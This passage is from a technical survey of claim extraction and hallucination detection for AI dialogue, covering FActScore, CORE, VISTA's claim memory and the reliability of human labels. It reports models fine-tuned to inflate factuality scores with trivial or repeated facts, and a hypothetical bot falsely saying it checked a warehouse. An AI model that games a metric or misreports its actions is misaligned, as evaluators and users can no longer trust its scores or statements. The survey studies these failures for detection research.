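The definition of an atomic fact doesn't determine where to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the example of a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York. It divides naturally into one claim per state, but it could be split further, down to "California exists". Models tend to split text too finely. The annotators who revised InstructGPT's lists of facts for FActScore merged facts in 34% of cases and split them in 18%. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, applied the FActScore instructions to ChatGPT answers averaging 67 tokens and got 8.7 facts per answer, many of them redundant.

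If the split is too coarse, a claim may still have several parts, and the checker may pass the whole claim after finding evidence for only one of them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring pattern among its misclassified claims.

Smaller claims also lose context. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a podcast about electric vehicles features a clash between a host with free-market views and John Smith, who supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a search might show that Smith opposes regulating some other industry, and the checker would then reject a claim that was correct in its original context. Missing context can also lead the checker to accept a claim on irrelevant evidence. For example, it could accept "Miller has been described as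 an architect", taken from a sentence about the architect of a president's immigration policies, because of a page about a man who designs buildings.

Atomic claims can also contain pronouns and vague references that are unclear on their own. Hu and colleagues give an example in which the FActScore instructions are used to split a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft whose success depends on several factors. One of the resulting facts is that "one factor" is "its performance in combat situations", which leaves unclear what the factor affects and whose performance it is. This weakness rarely shows in biographies. Three of the facts about Ylona Garcia begin with "she", which does no harm as long as the program searches only Garcia's own page.

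An extractor can easily miss a presupposition, such as the one in the reply about embroidery, because the sentence isn't about it. If the extractor lists only the statement about the speaker's knowledge, the judge never checks the presupposition, which is the part it could verify.

An extractor can also silently correct an error. If a reply gives a wrong date and the extractor writes down the right one, the checker approves a claim that the reply didn't make. The extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by requiring the extractor to copy claims exactly, however implausible or contradictory.

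Finally, giving every fact the same weight makes the score easy to inflate. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to fill biographies with trivia or to repeat safe facts in different words. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 54.0% with ordinary biographies, 83.0% with trivial ones and 78.0% with repetitive ones. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% by writing trivia. If a rule flags any reply with an unverified claim, padding that reply with verified claims doesn't prevent the flag.

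### Repairs

Jiang and colleagues' remedy works between splitting and checking. Their program, CORE, keeps only claims that don't follow from one another, so "Michael Collins was a pilot" earns nothing extra beside the claim that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11. It also weights each claim c by how informative it is,

w(c) = −log P(c | H),

where H is a set of statements that hold for nearly anyone, such as "this is a person". A claim that is almost certain given H has a weight close to zero. CORE then selects the compatible set with the largest total weight. With this filter, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the trivial ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's trivia fell to 0.7%.

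Other fixes change how claims are extracted. *VeriScore* (2024) drops strict atomicity and extracts only verifiable claims, skipping advice, fiction and opinions. Each claim describes a single event or state with the necessary details, such as time and place. The extractor works on one sentence at a time but also receives up to three sentences before it and one after it so that it can resolve pronouns.

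Adding context to a claim gives it more ways to fail. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) therefore require in *Molecular Facts* that a claim make sense on its own with as little added information as possible. Metropolitansky and Larson consider "makes sense on its own" too subjective and use a test instead. A model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, and the program looks up evidence for both the original and the rewritten claim. If the two verdicts differ, the missing context matters.

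They used this test, among others, to evaluate their own extraction method, Claimify, which takes a question and an answer and works through the answer sentence by sentence. It first removes anything that can't be verified. It then checks for ambiguity in what words refer to and in the grammar, and drops the sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on one interpretation given the context. Otherwise it splits the clarified sentence into claims, with inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

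Metropolitansky and Larson compared it with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. SAFE uses an extended version of FActScore's splitting prompt and adds context in a separate step. The full SAFE method also checks claims by web search. DnD splits the text and adds context in a single prompt.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable content captured | Unverifiable content left out | Claims that pass the context test (Google, Bing) |
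|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6%, 80.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3%, 79.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2%, 78.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4%, 78.6% |

The largest differences are in the middle columns. SAFE and DnD turn most opinions and other unverifiable remarks into claims, which a checker will then reject for lack of evidence. VeriScore avoids that but misses 44% of the verifiable content, so false statements in that content never reach the checker. Claimify does well on both counts, but its advantage on the context test is only one or two points, and it drops ambiguous sentences by design, which leaves some statements unchecked. GPT-4o did the extraction and most of the scoring, and Claimify's developers also designed the evaluation, although they reviewed samples by hand and mostly agreed with the model's labels.

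TriQua is designed to keep context without rejecting a whole claim over one wrong detail. Take a sentence that gives France's population in 2026 as 64.5 million, not counting the overseas departments. A bare atomic fact omits the year and the exclusion. A VeriScore claim includes both, but the whole claim counts as wrong even if only the year is wrong. TriQua stores a core statement (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. Each part counts as one unit, so a wrong year makes only one of the three units wrong. Repeated units are counted once. In the test on ChatGPT biographies, TriQua had the smallest average error with all five models that Liu and colleagues tried, but its error was less than one percentage point lower than VeriScore's each time. RefChecker, which reduces everything to plain three-part statements, sometimes correlated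 slightly better with the human scores. TriQua is probably more useful for showing which detail is wrong.

### When splitting improves detection

All these repairs matter only if splitting is worth doing. Hu and colleagues tested this by running the same checkers with and without splitting. Their data included single claims from Wikipedia (the WiCE dataset) and whole ChatGPT answers (part of the FELM dataset). They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported ones, so random guessing scores about 50%.

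| Checker and data | No splitting | VeriScore splitting | FActScore splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, Wikipedia claims | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck, Wikipedia claims | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| MiniCheck, ChatGPT answers | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, FActScore's splitting raised the score of AlignScore, a weak checker on this task, by two points but lowered that of the much stronger MiniCheck by nine. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Simpler claims are easier to check, but each additional claim adds a chance of a bad split or a failed search, and splitting helps little when the checker could already handle the full sentence.

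Much of the loss seems to come from bad splits rather than from splitting itself. When Hu and colleagues had a model find the errors in a list of claims and revise it, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers with FActScore splitting rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly better than with no splitting. On a set of political claims, the same revision added only half a percentage point. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that a fixed splitting rule works poorly when texts differ in how densely they pack facts, and adjusts the splitting to the text instead.

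The evidence given to a checker matters as much as the checker itself. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compares giving each part of a claim its own evidence with giving every part the same evidence for the whole claim. On the PHEMEPlus dataset, splitting claims raised F1 by about 6 points with separate evidence but made almost no difference with shared evidence. On another dataset, splitting with shared evidence lowered macro-F1 by nearly 7 points.

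*CREDENCE* (2026) reports the most favorable recent results for splitting. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter checker, splitting improved accuracy on all five test sets. The gain was 0.2 points on FEVER, where the claims are already simple, and 25.8 points on SciFact, which has complex scientific claims. This fits the idea that splitting helps most with small checkers and compound claims. The size of the largest gain is harder to trust, because the paper describes two incompatible ways of combining the verdicts on the parts. In one place it uses the majority verdict, and in another it rejects the whole claim if any part is refuted.

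The accuracy argument for splitting is weaker for strong models. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four facts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but made checking two to four times as expensive. A typical dialogue reply is short and comes with one short reference text for all its claims, which is closer to the conditions where splitting did little. Splitting such a reply still shows which claims failed.

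### Short turns in conversation

FActScore was a method for long texts about a single person, which are much easier to split into checkable claims than conversation is. For example, the second sentence of the reply about the Eiffel Tower is "Visitors can go up to three levels." A model that receives only this sentence can't tell which building it is about, so the claim it extracts would be nearly meaningless to a checker.

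Even a friendly remark can contain several claims. In one example from the extraction prompt that Lewis and colleagues wrote for VISTA, a museum guide greets a visitor by name and welcomes her to the museum. The sample answer lists two claims, one about the visitor's name and one about where the two of them are. In another example, a user asks for Pixar films and the assistant offers *Finding Nemo* as its personal favorite. This reply yields four claims, but only one, that *Finding Nemo* is a Pixar movie, is a fact about the world that can be checked against a reference text.

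Lewis and colleagues used FActScore as a baseline, but passed the whole turn to the extractor instead of first splitting it into sentences. They explain that assistant turns are often short and elliptical, so splitting them separates pronouns from what they refer to and loses claims that the turn only implies. Restoring the original sentence splitting lowered the baseline's accuracy on AIS by 11.4% with DeepSeek-V3 as the checking model and by 4.4% with GPT-4o. On FaithDial, the drops were 11.7% and 4.8%. The FActScore results in their comparison therefore come from a modified version that suits dialogue better than the published one.

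Short turns also make the share of supported claims less informative. One wrong verdict moves the score by about 3 points in a ChatGPT biography with 35 facts, but by 25 points in a turn with four claims. Lewis and colleagues give each turn a yes-or-no verdict and count it as unverifiable if any claim fails, so a single extraction error can change the verdict for the whole turn.

Keeping the turn in one piece only helps resolve references to things mentioned in that turn. The modified baseline still has no access to the rest of the conversation, so when the whole reply is "he was 25 years old", neither the extractor nor the checker can identify "he" as George Harrison.

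## Checking a conversation turn by turn

VISTA, the method that Lewis and colleagues designed for dialogue, supplies the missing context in two ways. The model that extracts claims reads everything said so far, and the model that checks them gets a list of claims from earlier turns. In short pseudocode:

```
memory = starting knowledge      (empty in the experiments)

for each assistant turn, in order:
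    claims = EXTRACT(conversation so far, turn)
    for each claim:
        label = VERIFY(claim, memory, reference text)
        if label is not "verified":
            label = SORT(claim, memory, reference text)
    add verified claims and opinions to memory
    flag the turn if any claim is not verified
```

EXTRACT, VERIFY and SORT are prompts for a language model, and the memory is the list of accumulated claims. A reply with four claims, two of which fail verification, takes seven model calls: one to extract, four to verify and two to sort.

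### What each stage does

The memory can start with facts about the assistant that no retrieved passage would contain. In one sample input, a virtual tour guide's memory starts with the facts that it works at a museum, that the museum is called COSI and that it can talk about the exhibits. The test sets don't define what an assistant knows beforehand, so Lewis and colleagues started every experiment with an empty memory. The effect of including such facts is therefore unknown.

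EXTRACT receives the conversation so far and the turn to be checked. Lewis and colleagues tell the model to list every factual or belief-based statement in that turn, including what the speaker only implies, and to replace words like "he" and "it" with names. The model must include inaccurate statements as well, which guards against it silently correcting errors such as a wrong date. The output is a numbered list of claims that make sense on their own, and six worked examples show what it should look like.

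VERIFY receives one claim at a time, together with the memory and the reference text for the current turn, but not the conversation. The model must label the claim "verified" or "unverifiable" using only these two sources. Six more examples show how strict it should be. In one, the text says that harvesting cork doesn't harm the tree and can be repeated every 9 to 12 years, so the model should accept the claim that the tree keeps growing. Another text describes the Cleveland Guardians as a baseball team from Ohio, which isn't enough to accept that they are the only one there. Lewis and colleagues write that they also tell the model to accept earlier claims as support only if these remain consistent with the current context. The published prompt contains neither this instruction nor a rule for conflicts between the memory and the reference text.

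A claim that fails goes to SORT, along with the same memory and reference text. The model gives it one of four labels (opinion, contradicted, lacking evidence or abstention) and a brief explanation. "Verified" is not an option, so this stage can't undo a wrong rejection. The prompt limits use of the memory to checking for contradictions with earlier turns. Yet its definition of "contradicted" mentions only the reference text, as does its one example of a contradiction, a claim that an outdoor laboratory is indoors. Lewis and colleagues' description of the method also counts claims that contradict earlier verified facts, but a model that follows the prompt's definition literally could label these "lacking evidence".

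The program then adds the verified claims and the opinions to the memory and discards the rest. After the invented reply about the Eiffel Tower, the memory would contain the claim about the builder and the remark about dusk, but not the three levels or the unknown length of the queue. Because the program updates the memory at the end of the turn, claims in the same reply can't support one another.

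### Presuppositions and references

The reply "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" presupposes a fact about embroidery. A presupposition survives negation, since "I knew that embroidery is a needlework technique" takes the same fact for granted. Lewis and colleagues make presuppositions mandatory in the extraction prompt and use this sentence to explain what they mean. The correct output has two claims:

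- Embroidery is a needlework technique.
- The assistant didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique.

VERIFY can check the claim about embroidery against a passage on the subject. The claim about what the assistant knew goes to SORT, because a passage is very unlikely to cover it. Two labels fit this second claim. It expresses a lack of knowledge, which counts as abstention under the prompt. But the assistant isn't declining to answer anything, so the claim could equally be a remark about personal experience. The program flags the turn under either label, even if the passage confirms the only checkable fact in it.

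Some sentences contain both a presupposition and a reference to an earlier turn. In another worked example, the assistant says it is a fan of Iron Man and the user mentions Robert Downey Jr. The assistant replies, "I didn't know that RDJ was in that movie." The sample answer lists three claims: that Iron Man is a movie, that Robert Downey Jr. was in it, and that the assistant didn't know this. To produce them, the extractor has to expand the initials and find the film's name two turns back. If it leaves "that movie" in the claim, VERIFY cannot identify the movie.

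Lewis and colleagues show the effect on a verdict with a FaithDial conversation about the Chainsmokers. The assistant introduces them as an American DJ and production duo, and the user asks for more. The assistant then says that "the EDM-pop duo" achieved a breakthrough with their 2014 song "#Selfie". VISTA extracts three claims and fills in the band's name in each: the Chainsmokers are an EDM-pop duo, they achieved a breakthrough, and they achieved it with that song. The reference text supports all three, and human annotators who saw the conversation agreed, although the original dataset had labeled the turn unsupported.

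Lewis and colleagues suspect that the original annotators couldn't tell which duo the reply meant, but the reference text opens with the band's name and continues with almost the same sentence as the reply. A reader could have identified the duo without the earlier turns, so the original label may simply be a mistake.

### Elvis Presley in the memory

The memory matters when the evidence for a claim is no longer in the current reference text, as in the FaithDial conversation about Elvis Presley and Michael Jackson. When the assistant first says that everyone called "him" the king of rock and roll, EXTRACT replaces "him" with the name, and the claim "Elvis Presley was called the king of rock and roll" enters the memory. The claim is still there when the assistant compares Presley with Jackson.

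| Claim in the later reply | Where the support is | Label with accumulated claims | Label without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jackson was the king of pop | reference text | verified | verified |
| Elvis was the king of rock and roll | memory | verified | lacking evidence |

The memory saves the result of an earlier check in a single line, so VISTA doesn't have to keep every passage from the conversation. The support here is somewhat loose, because the memory records that people called Elvis the king of rock and roll, while the later claim is that he was the king. VERIFY has to treat these as equivalent, just as it does for Jackson, whom the passage describes as "dubbed" the King of Pop.

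Lewis and colleagues don't show the reference text for the earlier turn, so it is unclear how the claim about Elvis got into the memory. If that text supported the claim, the memory contains evidence for the later reply, but if SORT labeled the claim an opinion, the only support for the reply is what the assistant said before.

The memory might not change the verdict on the turn. The later reply also says that Elvis's songs were probably pretty good, which is an opinion. If the extractor lists it, the program flags the turn with or without the accumulated claims. This may be one reason removing the memory made almost no difference to VISTA's accuracy on FaithDial.

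### What the memory lets through

Lewis and colleagues relate the memory to common ground, the linguistic term for what participants in a conversation treat as shared knowledge. They intend a stricter version that tracks what is verifiably true, not merely believed. Storing opinions undermines that aim because VERIFY accepts anything in the memory as support, and the entries in the sample prompts do not show whether they came from a document or from the assistant.

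VISTA stores claims that it labels as opinions, so an opinion can fail the first time and pass the second. When the assistant first says that the Eiffel Tower is loveliest at dusk, VISTA labels this an opinion. If the assistant repeats the remark two turns later, VERIFY finds it in the memory and can label it verified. This does little harm when the remark is about a view, but the opinion label also covers personal experience. Suppose a customer-service bot says, "I checked with the warehouse this morning," without having checked. VISTA flags the turn but stores the claim, so VERIFY can find support in the memory the next time the bot says it has checked.

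Storing opinions lets an assistant that called *Finding Nemo* its favorite film refer back to that, and lets a checker detect if the favorite changes. Marking each entry as verified or as the assistant's own statement would keep these benefits, and VERIFY could then accept the assistant's statements as evidence of what it had said, but not of what is true.

Unsupported factual claims are not supposed to enter the memory, but they do whenever a model mislabels them as verified or as opinions. Lewis and colleagues compared the models' labels with human ones. Of the 213 claims that people labeled as lacking evidence, GPT-5 labeled 41 as verified and 20 as opinions, so 29% would have entered its memory. The figure is 31% for DeepSeek-V3, 75% for Qwen3-32B and 92% for Mistral-7B. Any claim that gets in can support its own repetition for the rest of the conversation, and Lewis and colleagues acknowledge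 that early errors can spread in this way. The pipeline also never deletes entries, so a claim stays in the memory even if the assistant later takes it back.

VISTA can also miss contradictions between claims that its memory leaves out. If an assistant says that visitors can go up to three levels of the Eiffel Tower and later says two, and no passage mentions either number, VISTA stores neither claim. It can flag both turns for lack of evidence, but it has no record of the first claim to compare with the second. VISTA can also miss a contradiction when the current reference text supports the new claim. VERIFY may then accept the claim without passing it to SORT, the only stage that checks for contradictions.

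The memory also lacks the user's statements, because VISTA extracts claims only from the assistant's turns. When the museum guide in the extraction example greets the visitor as Marie, her name is in neither the memory nor the reference text. VERIFY will therefore probably reject the claim about her name, even though she gave it one turn earlier.

### Giving the checker the whole conversation

A variant called VISTA+ctx adds the full conversation to the VERIFY and SORT prompts, alongside the memory. Lewis and colleagues introduced it after the default version missed many contradictions between turns. In one conversation, the assistant says it has a brother who lives out of town and later says its brother lives in the city. These claims are compatible in isolation, because the assistant might have two brothers, but the conversation makes it clear that both are about the same one.

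VISTA+ctx detected contradictions better with all five models tested. The accumulated claims still helped, since removing them made most of the models noticeably worse. Lewis and colleagues' explanation is that the assistant's earlier commitments are easier to spot in a short list than in the raw conversation.

They leave the conversation out of the default version to keep verification focused on textual evidence and to limit prompt length. They also report that including it at this stage has little effect on the test sets with reference texts. One likely reason is that the original annotators had to judge replies against the document alone, so a detector can't score better on those labels by using the conversation well. In their own relabeling of 227 turns, Lewis and colleagues found only six originally labeled unsupported that were supported once the conversation was taken into account.

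Including the conversation is risky because it contains everything the assistant has said, including claims that VISTA has already rejected. A model that finds "Visitors can go up to three levels" in an earlier turn may accept the same statement when it comes up again. The model should use the conversation to interpret a claim without treating it as proof, which is hard to enforce in a prompt. Results on contradictions don't show whether VISTA+ctx uses the conversation this way.

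### Detectors with other units and labels

DialFact, which predates VISTA by several years, gives a single label to the last turn of a conversation. A system first decides whether the turn contains anything verifiable, then retrieves sentences from Wikipedia, and finally labels the turn as supported, refuted or "not enough information". In one conversation about Ireland, a speaker asks whether the other has ever visited. Gupta and colleagues classify the answer "I haven't been but want to!" as non-verifiable, and all non-verifiable turns automatically get the label "not enough information". A reply that calls Ireland the most popular tourist location in Europe gets the same label, because it makes a factual claim without evidence. Of the 3,935 test turns with this label, 1,389 are personal remarks, which only the first step distinguishes from unsupported factual claims.

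In another response in that conversation, the speaker says they haven't been to Ireland and asks whether it is an island in the North Atlantic. DialFact labels the response as supported because the part that can be checked is right. VISTA would presumably extract the statement about not having been there as a claim, label it an opinion and flag the turn, so the two methods would give opposite verdicts despite agreeing on every fact.

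FineDialFact applies DialFact's final three labels to single claims. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) collected replies from people and several language models, split them into claims and labeled 1,000 of these: 381 as supported, 97 as refuted and 522 as lacking enough information. The checking model reads the claim, the retrieved Wikipedia passages and the earlier conversation. It therefore has the context that VISTA+ctx adds, but no separate memory. Lewis and colleagues object that the label for claims lacking enough information combines opinions with facts that lack evidence. In the version that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) presented at the LREC conference, the best F1 is 0.74 on the half of the data about open-domain questions.

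A checker can have the conversation available and still use it incorrectly. Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *Better Scores, Worse Grounding*, fine-tuned models for this kind of checking and found a higher macro-F1 in all 18 comparisons, but some labels that had been right became wrong. In one example, the conversation makes clear that "it" refers to a diet, and the model labels the claim correctly before fine-tuning but incorrectly afterwards.

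DiaHalu labels whole dialogues. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 hold 1,103 conversations on general knowledge, everyday tasks, small talk and mathematics. The conversations last six to ten rounds, 6.9 on average. Annotators found hallucinations in 43% of them and sorted these into five types: false facts, incoherence, irrelevance, overreliance and reasoning errors. Incoherence includes contradicting an earlier turn. Overreliance means trusting the context too much, for example by answering a question that has no answer. VISTA has no label for irrelevance, so a well-supported but off-topic reply passes. At the time, detectors did poorly on whole dialogues. Among models given a plain prompt, GPT-4 had the best F1, 50% compared with 44% for random guessing, and it missed 62% of the dialogues with hallucinations. Chen, Li and colleagues read DiaHalu's results as a sign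 that inaccuracies accumulate over a conversation instead of getting corrected. If so, assistants build on their earlier errors, which is when a contaminated memory does the most damage.

*TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the assistant's earlier statements in the opposite way. It checks emotional-support conversations in which the assistant can look up places, weather or news. After every assistant turn, a model reads the whole dialogue but judges only the latest turn. It first looks for facts or advice that depend on the outside world, such as a named place or the time of an event. Comforting words and generic tips, such as keeping a journal, don't count. The model then splits the relevant content into small units and counts each one as supported only if the user stated it earlier or a tool returned it.

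If an assistant invents a nearby café and mentions it again in its next turn, the TEA-Bench checker should flag both turns, because neither the user nor a tool supplied the name. VISTA could pass the second mention if its model had labeled the first one a recommendation and stored it. The TEA-Bench rule would also allow the assistant to repeat the name if the user had answered, "Thanks, I'll try Café Luna," because the name would then have come from the user.

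Compared with human checks of 150 replies, the TEA-Bench checker had a precision of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.82, which implies that it missed about a quarter of the hallucinated replies. Sui and colleagues report hallucinated replies as a share of all replies and as a share of replies with factual content. For Qwen3-Next-80B without tools, these shares average 42% and 62%. An assistant that mostly offers sympathy can have a low share of hallucinated replies overall and still be unreliable when it states facts.

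| Method or test set | What receives a label | Permitted evidence | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | each claim in an assistant turn | reference text and accumulated claims | verified, opinion, contradicted, lacking evidence, abstention |
| DialFact | the last turn | Wikipedia sentences | verifiable or not; supported, refuted, not enough information |
| FineDialFact | each claim in the last turn | Wikipedia passages and the conversation | supported, refuted, not enough information |
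| DiaHalu | the whole dialogue | general knowledge and the dialogue itself | hallucinated or not, with five types |
| TEA-Bench checker | the latest assistant turn | the user's statements and tool results | factual content or not; hallucinated or not |

### Finding where a conversation goes wrong

Other detectors and benchmarks from 2026 deal with long conversations without keeping a running list of verified claims. *Temporal Graph Network* (Rathore, Aneesh and Singh, 2026) represents a conversation as a graph whose nodes are turns. Links connect neighboring turns and turns that mention the same person or thing, so the two turns about Elvis would be linked however far apart they were. A trained classifier combines information along these links and gives one verdict for the whole dialogue, including the type of hallucination. It did slightly better than existing methods. *HalluHard* (2026)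 checks individual claims where it can, by testing whether each cited reference is correct and supports the claim. It judges programming replies as a whole because they usually have no citations.

VISTA can flag several turns in a row without showing that they all repeat one mistake. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can trace such a chain back to its start. The test uses records of AI agents planning, calling tools and interpreting the results, some with planted errors. A model has to decide whether a record contains a hallucination and, if so, name the earliest step that contains one. It may also answer "uncertain" for half credit, so a model that always gave that answer would score 50% on the yes-or-no question. The best of 14 models scored 72% on the English records and 65% on the Chinese ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difficulty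 to the need to combine information from the whole record, a task in which general knowledge helps little.

In *DialFork*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) look for the first turn that departs from a required procedure, even if every statement is true. They generated 2,134 conversations that followed a set procedure, such as booking an apartment viewing. They then produced 16 altered versions of each by rerunning it with the same opening and giving the assistant a disruptive instruction partway through. In one simplified example, the assistant asks for the user's name and then announces that the viewing is booked, without asking which apartment the user wants to see. VISTA could flag the announcement as unsupported, but it can't detect that a step was skipped. If the assistant instead kept asking the user to confirm a name it already had, there might be no false claim to find.

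## The human labels that detectors are scored against

A detector's measured accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the labels in a test set. If a label is wrong, a correct verdict counts as an error and a wrong verdict may count as correct. Suppose a detector with two possible verdicts is truly right with probability A, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. Then

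measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e.

With 15% of the labels wrong, even a perfect detector scores only 85%.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect on TRIVIA+ by adding errors to its labels. One of their detectors, the Claude judge with three misjudged examples in its prompt, matched 73.8% of the carefully checked labels. When they flipped 15% of the labels at random, its measured accuracy fell to 65.6%, close to the 66.7% that the formula predicts. Accuracy fell less when the 15% came from annotators whom the others had outvoted, to 68.4% or 71.6% depending on how the dissenting labels were chosen. Their likely explanation is that people err mostly on hard items, where the detector is often wrong too.

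When Chen and colleagues instead scored the same detector against a judge model's labels, about 75% of which were right, its measured accuracy rose to 93.0%. The labels apparently came from the same model as the detector, with nearly the same prompt, so repeating the labels' mistakes counted as correct.

Even when the labels contain no outright mistakes, a detector's score depends on how researchers turn human judgments into a reference. Belikova and Rykov (2026) show this in *Mycelium*, using answers in which several people had marked the hallucinated passages. They treated each person's marks as a detector's output and scored them against everyone else's. The F1 for exactly matching passages was 0.29 when the reference contained only the text that most of the others had marked, and 0.07 when it contained everything that anyone else had marked.

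### Relabeling 227 turns

Lewis and colleagues relabeled 140 conversations from their test data, 40 each from AIS, BEGIN and FADE and 20 from FaithDial, with 227 assistant turns to label. Three linguistics undergraduates labeled the turns after an hour of live training and a 15-minute video. For each turn, they saw the conversation, the reference text and a list of claims that DeepSeek-V3 had extracted. They could add, edit or delete claims, and they gave each claim one of VISTA's five labels. A majority vote settled most disagreements, and the three discussed any claim on which they all differed. This produced 888 labeled claims.

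In one conversation, a speaker claims to be an engineer who knows some accounting, and adds that modern accounting dates from 1494. The reference text confirms the date. A person judging the whole reply might pass it, since its only historical statement is correct. But the claim list also includes the two statements about the speaker, which the reference text can't confirm, so the turn should fail under VISTA's rule.

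To measure how consistently the students chose labels, Lewis and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were handed out at random. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with more than two annotators. The result was 0.832, calculated before any disagreements were resolved. With the label shares in this sample, chance alone would produce disagreement on about 65% of claims, so an alpha of 0.832 means that two students gave the same claim the same label about 89% of the time.

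That figure covers only claims that both students in a pair listed in identical or very similar wording. On average, about a quarter of each student's claims had no counterpart in the other's list. The overlap would probably have been smaller if the students had written their lists from scratch instead of starting from DeepSeek's.

The new labels differ from the original ones on 60 of the 227 turns, or 26.4%.

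| Original label | Verified in the new labels | Unverified in the new labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 30 | 52 | 82 |
| Not supported | 8 | 137 | 145 |
| Total | 38 | 189 | 227 |

Of the 82 turns originally labelled verified, 52 were relabelled unsupported, while eight turns changed from unsupported to verified. The VISTA paper's first author sorted the 52 by cause and found that 34 contained unsupported or contradicted facts, while 18 contained mainly opinions or expressions of uncertainty. Of the eight, six became verifiable once the annotators took the conversation into account, and the other two had garbled text.

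Of the 60 changed labels, the 18 on turns with opinions or uncertainty may have been correct under the original rules. In FADE, for example, opinions never count against a reply. On the other 42 turns, or 18.5% of the sample, the two sets of labels disagree for other reasons.

### What a constant answer scores

A program that always answers "unverified" matches the original labels on 145 of the 227 turns (63.9%) and the new labels on 189 (83.3%). The 19-point gain comes entirely from the change in labels.

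VISTA's turn-level accuracy against the new labels ranges from 79.7% to 92.5%, depending on the model that runs it. Converting these percentages to turn counts shows how much of the accuracy exceeds the majority baseline.

| Verdicts from | Correct turns (of 227) | Accuracy | Difference from the baseline, in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA with GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3 | 210 | 92.5% | +21 |
| VISTA with GPT-4o | 207 | 91.2% | +18 |
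| VISTA with Qwen3-8B | 204 | 89.9% | +15 |
| VISTA with Qwen3-32B | 196 | 86.3% | +7 |
| VISTA with Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B | 191 | 84.1% | +2 |
| Always "unverified" | 189 | 83.3% | 0 |
| VISTA with Llama-3.1-70B | 181 | 79.7% | −8 |
| The original labels | 167 | 73.6% | −22 |

An accuracy of 84% here is only two correct turns more than a baseline that labels every turn as not verified. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 do much better, with 17 errors each against the baseline's 38. Each labels 210 turns correctly, and only 189 turns are not verified, so each must have passed at least 21 of the 38 verified turns.

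The last row treats the original labels as a detector's verdicts. They do worse than the constant answer, and their kappa with the new labels is only about 0.35. Conversely, a detector that reproduced the new labels perfectly would score 73.6% against the original ones. If the full test sets resemble this sample, differences between good detectors with benchmark scores near 73.6% may reflect quirks of the original labels as much as skill.

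### How far to trust the new labels

Before the students saw the sample, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the first version of every claim list, and its VISTA labels were used to choose some of the conversations. To make sure that rare cases appeared, Lewis and colleagues included five conversations that DeepSeek had labelled as containing abstentions and five that it had labelled as containing contradictions from each test set. These make up as many as 40 of the 140 conversations, including half of the FaithDial ones. Both labels make a turn unverified, so this selection probably raised the share of unverified turns, and 83.3% shouldn't be read as the rate in the original datasets.

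DeepSeek's choices were not especially reliable either. It picked 20 conversations because they seemed to contain contradictions, but the students labeled only eight claims as contradicted in the whole sample. Some contradictions may have been in turns that nobody labeled. DeepSeek is also tied for the highest accuracy in the table above, and it may have benefited from being tested on claims it had largely written.

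The categories also favor VISTA, because the students sorted claims into VISTA's five labels and a turn passed or failed by VISTA's rule. A detector that treated opinions differently would score lower even if it identified every false statement. The study also has no control group that judged whole turns with the same training and instructions. Lewis and colleagues suggest that splitting replies into claims may have made the students look more carefully, but acknowledge that the instructions or the framing of the task could explain some of the extra failures.

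Independent evidence does suggest that one of the four test sets, BEGIN, contains many wrong labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, sampled 160 replies from BEGIN and had several language models label them. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers reviewed the reply without seeing either label. They concluded that 21.2% of the original labels in the sample were wrong, and estimated that at least 15.8% are wrong in the whole dataset. In one case, the reference text calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labelled "inconsistent". That label was too strict, unlike most of the wrong labels in the VISTA sample, so leniency alone doesn't explain the original annotators' errors.

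The review could not find errors that both the models and the original annotators made, so the true share of wrong labels may be higher. Correcting the labels also changed the ranking of detectors. Across BEGIN and three other datasets, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while a small fine-tuned model fell from second to eighth place among nine. Part of GPT-4's gain came from the correction method, because a label could change only if the group of models disagreed with it, and GPT-4 was in that group.

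The same study shows how much the choice of annotators matters. Nahum and colleagues paid crowd workers with minimal qualifications to label 400 of the examples, with three workers labeling each one. The workers agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.07.

### One verdict for a whole text

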